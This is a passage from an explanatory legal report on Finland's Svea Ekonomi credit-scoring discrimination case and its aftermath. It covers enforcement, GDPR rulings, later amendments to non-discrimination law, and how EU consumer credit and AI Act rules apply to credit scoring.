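According to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman's report to Parliament, *Yhdenvertaisuusvaltuutetun kertomus eduskunnalle 2026*, a conditional fine can be collected only after a new breach of the same kind. A party must then use its own resources to file a new application with the Tribunal.

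A case against another lender, the instant-loan company J.W.-Yhtiöt, shows how a conditional fine works. According to the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority (KKV) notice *The Market Court rules that J.W.-Yhtiöt Oy must pay a conditional fine*, the Market Court imposed a ban on the company in 2012 over missing information in its marketing. In 2018 the company advertised loans on trams and television without stating the key terms, and one advertisement ran 117 times on three channels. The Consumer Ombudsman, who supervises consumer law, applied to the court, which ordered the company to pay the EUR 50,000 fine and doubled the sum for any further breach.

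Anyone with a television could have noticed that breach, but a customer refused credit by Svea Ekonomi after the ruling would have seen only the refusal. The customer would have had to find out what went into the score before complaining about it.

### The appeal that Svea Ekonomi announced and dropped

Pasi Väre, the head of the Finnish branch, said that the company would appeal to the administrative court. He mainly objected that no outside body could set the company's lending criteria. Taken literally, this objection would also apply to the Consumer Protection Act, which already required lenders to look at an applicant's finances. The Tribunal had not told the company whom to accept, and the company could still refuse anyone who could not afford the credit.

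Väre's other complaint, that the whole industry used similar scoring, was fairer, because an order against one company would leave its competitors free to keep using the cheaper method until somebody challenged them too. Kirsi Pimiä, then the Ombudsman, said she planned to examine other consumer lenders and work more closely with the authorities supervising them.

Pimiä believed that an appeal would lead an administrative court to consider this kind of potentially discriminatory use of statistics for the first time. But according to AlgorithmWatch, Svea Ekonomi did not appeal, and the decision became final. It is unclear why the company changed its mind.

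No higher court therefore reviewed the Tribunal's reasoning, and there are few similar Finnish rulings. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025), a Council of Europe report from December 2025, calls the case "the only well-known judgment" on discrimination and automated decision-making in Finland. That wording allows for lesser-known rulings, and the report is mainly about public administration. Its one-sentence summary of the case lists residence, age and gender but leaves out mother tongue.

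### What is known about compliance

The public record does not show whether Svea Ekonomi complied. It contains no application to enforce the fine, no record of payment, no follow-up check by the Ombudsman and no statement from the company about what it changed. Shortly after the ruling, Väre said the company was still considering what to do. The lack of a demand for payment is only weak evidence of compliance, because enforcement depends on someone discovering a new breach.

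The company's privacy notice of June 2018, issued during the six-month period, offered manual processing, which may be a sign of change. But the notice still listed age as a factor, and it may have been a response to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) more than to the Tribunal's order. The GDPR had started to apply on 25 May, and it requires companies to inform people about automated decisions.

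FIN-FSA's criticism of some lenders in April 2026 suggests that the ruling had not ended the practice across the industry.

### The Data Protection Ombudsman's decision of 2019

Another customer's complaint led to a second decision against Svea Ekonomi. The two customers are easy to confuse because both were buying building supplies, but the second was 83, according to GDPR Register, a website that summarised a newspaper report on the case. The shop had promised him an invoice and had outsourced its invoicing to Svea Ekonomi, which phoned him the next day to say he did not qualify for credit.

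The Data Protection Ombudsman, Reijo Aarnio, handled this complaint and also opened a case on his own initiative about the information the company gave its customers. According to the notice on the EDPB website, he rejected the company's use of a fixed upper age limit. He relied on the definition of credit information in the Credit Information Act, and found that age alone does not describe a person's solvency, willingness to pay or ability to deal with their commitments. The same could be said of gender or mother tongue, although he did not have to rule on those.

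He also found that the company's online credit service made automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person. The article allows such decisions where they are necessary for a contract, and Aarnio placed the service in this category. Svea Ekonomi could therefore continue to automate its lending, provided it let customers ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

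Aarnio ordered the company to change how it processed personal data when assessing creditworthiness. It also had to explain to the complainant the logic of the automated decision, its role in the refusal and its consequences for him. The company had to rewrite its general notices as well, because they were too vague for applicants to understand the grounds for a decision. In 2015, it had initially told the first applicant that its decision needed no justification.

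The company did not challenge the decision, which became enforceable. It had until 30 April 2019 to report what it had changed, but the public record does not show what it reported.

This second case raises some doubt about compliance with the Tribunal's order. Svea Ekonomi said its automatic processing had ignored the older man's financial position. If this was still true after the six months ran out in autumn 2018, the company had kept the main defect that the Tribunal condemned. But the notice gives no date for the refusal or the company's account, so both may predate the deadline. An upper age limit also differs from a score built on four characteristics, and the Tribunal would have had to decide whether it counted as a repetition.

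The two Finnish authorities dealt with the same company separately, in response to different complaints and under different laws. Xenidis recommends closer cooperation between them because cases on algorithmic discrimination may involve both data protection and non-discrimination rights. She notes that Belgium's data protection authority ruled in 2023 on credit scoring by a car-sharing company, but that the decision did not directly concern discrimination.

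### The 2023 changes to the Non-Discrimination Act

Parliament has since changed some of the rules that limited the first applicant's case. The Finnish Government's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lag om ändring av diskrimineringslagen*, a bill from 2022, proposed amendments to the Non-Discrimination Act from 1 June 2023. Three of them matter here:

- The Tribunal can hear a case that has no named victim.
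- It can recommend that the discriminating party pay the victim compensation.
- The time limit for claiming compensation in court stops running while the Tribunal handles the case.

The third change would have helped the man refused credit in July 2015, whose two years had apparently run out before the Tribunal ruled. If the two-year period had been paused when the Ombudsman announced the request to the Tribunal, he would have had about five months left after the decision.

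The first change matters more for scoring systems in general, because people rarely know why a computer refused them. In the 2026 report, the Ombudsman confirms that it can now take a discriminatory AI system to the Tribunal without an identified victim, and that the Tribunal can again attach a conditional fine. The Ombudsman adds that it lacks the resources to do enough of this supervision on its own initiative.

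A recommendation of compensation is not binding. If the other side refuses to pay, the victim must still go to a district court, where the legal costs at stake are often several times the compensation claimed. The Ombudsman, now Rainer Hiltunen, wants Parliament to let the Tribunal order compensation itself, as similar boards in Norway and Denmark can. He also wants the Tribunal to be able to impose an immediate penalty, which could depend on the organisation's turnover. The Svea Ekonomi order carried no penalty for the first proven offence, a gap that an immediate penalty would have closed.

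### Better data about borrowers

Painilainen's (2025) law thesis at the University of Lapland, *Kuluttajan luottokelpoisuuden arviointi kuluttajaluotoissa*, traces the rule against lending on statistics alone to a 2012 government bill. But lenders had no quick way to check an applicant's finances when Svea Ekonomi refused the man.

Since spring 2024, the positive credit register has given lenders data on incomes and existing loans. When the Ministry of Justice consulted on the plan for the register, the Ombudsman's office replied in *Lausuntopyyntö työryhmän mietinnöstä positiivista luottotietorekisteriä koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2021). The office welcomed the working group's discussion of how the register might reduce the use of discriminatory criteria in scoring. The working group had also cited the Tribunal's case law.

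The office also asked the ministry to mention the bans on direct and indirect discrimination explicitly in the explanatory text on creditworthiness assessments. It was especially concerned about indirect discrimination, given the growing use of AI and algorithms. Painilainen gives the example of an AI system that learns to associate a postcode with an ethnic group. This can happen even when a lender has income data, because the lender can add the postcode to the same model.

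The register does not show business income, so a self-employed person with good earnings may appear to have none. Painilainen reports that this has made it considerably harder for some self-employed people to borrow. A lender that relied on the register alone would again misjudge an individual, though for a different reason.

### The new consumer credit rules

EU Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit prohibits lenders from discriminating against consumers living in the EU because of their nationality, place of residence or any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to a summary by Estonia's equality commissioner. Article 21 includes sex, language and age, so the directive mentions, directly or by reference, all four characteristics used in the Svea Ekonomi score. However, "place of residence" may refer mainly to living in another member state, and it is uncertain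 whether it protects someone with a rural address.

The directive also lets lenders offer different conditions of access to credit if objective criteria justify them. A lender could argue that default statistics are objective. That argument would conflict with the *Test-Achats* judgment on insurance if applied to gender, but it might have better prospects for age.

The directive's rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, and the Finnish government's bill to implement them, HE 120/2025, proposed the same date. According to Painilainen, the bill would let lenders continue to use statistical methods in creditworthiness assessments, but not rely on them entirely. Assessments would have to draw on the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, in proportion to the type, length, value and risks of the credit.

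One example in the bill resembles the 2015 purchase. For a small, low-risk, one-time, interest-free credit, the lender would check the registers and ask the consumer about other significant expenses. These checks take little work even for a single purchase, which further weakens the cost argument.

The bill would also give applicants more information:

- A lender that automates any part of the assessment would have to say so, and tell consumers that they can get a clear explanation, give their own view and ask for a review.
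- A lender that refuses an application would have to tell the consumer promptly and, on request, give the reason in writing.

The lender need only give the main ground for the refusal in writing, because the details may be trade secrets. A lender's lawyers might therefore consider "Your credit score was too low" sufficient, although the applicant could not learn from it whether gender or language affected the decision. The explanation of the automated assessment would be more useful for discovering discrimination.

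The directive also excludes some sensitive data from the assessment, such as ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. But the exclusion does not explicitly list gender, age or mother tongue, and would not by itself have stopped Svea Ekonomi from using its score.

The bill's new sanction is aimed at lenders that grant credit carelessly. If a lender failed to assess a borrower properly, the borrower would owe no interest or other credit costs for the whole term of the loan. The sanction would not help applicants who were wrongly refused, because they have no loan, so they would still depend on discrimination law.

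### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them credit scores are high-risk. The commissioner explains that such systems can determine whether people get money or essential services such as housing and electricity, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. The Act requires measures such as risk management, quality management and transparency. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

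The Act might not have covered Svea Ekonomi's score. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate an output. Converting each group's share of bad records into points by a fixed formula involves little such inference. Xenidis points out that simpler rule-based systems that fall outside the definition can also discriminate.

That gap is less serious than it looks, because the AI Act does not decide what counts as discrimination. The Ombudsman stresses in the 2026 report that Finnish authorities judge this under equality law. A lender can therefore break the Non-Discrimination Act even if it uses only a simple points table with no AI, or has completed all the paperwork for a high-risk system.

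The AI Act could still help the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman gather evidence. Article 77 lets authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation on high-risk systems and request tests of them, and the Ombudsman is one of these authorities in Finland. The office could then rely less on what a lender chose to explain to one dissatisfied customer.

### The Estonian opinion on gender

In February 2026, Estonia's equality commissioner, Christian Veske, considered a harder case than the Finnish one. The scoring firm he examined looked at individual behaviour, including payment defaults, enforcement proceedings and earlier credit enquiries, so it could argue that gender was a limited addition to an assessment of the person. Svea Ekonomi could not credibly make that argument about its score.

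Veske still concluded that lenders may not distinguish between men and women when assessing creditworthiness. Pimiä had taken a milder position in 2018, when she told MTV Uutiset that asking for an applicant's gender was not a problem in itself. She objected to decisions based mainly on protected characteristics.

Veske has a solid basis in the EU directive that *Test-Achats* also relies on, which has only narrow exceptions, such as services intended mainly for one sex. His argument from Estonian lending law is weaker. He argues that the law gives no basis for using demographic characteristics because it directs lenders to financial facts. But he acknowledges elsewhere that lenders may use indicators besides those the law requires, so gender's absence from the list does not settle whether they may use it.

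His argument from the AI Act is the weakest. He infers from the high-risk classification that a lender may not use gender directly to assess credit risk, but the classification imposes duties on those who build and use a system and does not by itself ban any variable.

The opinion also does not examine the expiry date of a person's right of residence. The person who contacted Veske said that the model used this date and gave a better rating to people without one. If citizens have no such date and many foreigners do, this would favour citizens and raise a question about ethnic origin similar to the one the Finnish Tribunal did not need to decide.

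Veske asked lenders to stop using gender, make automated decisions explainable and check their models regularly for discriminatory effects. His request applied to lenders generally, whereas the Finnish Tribunal's order applied only to Svea Ekonomi, but his request included no prohibition or conditional fine.
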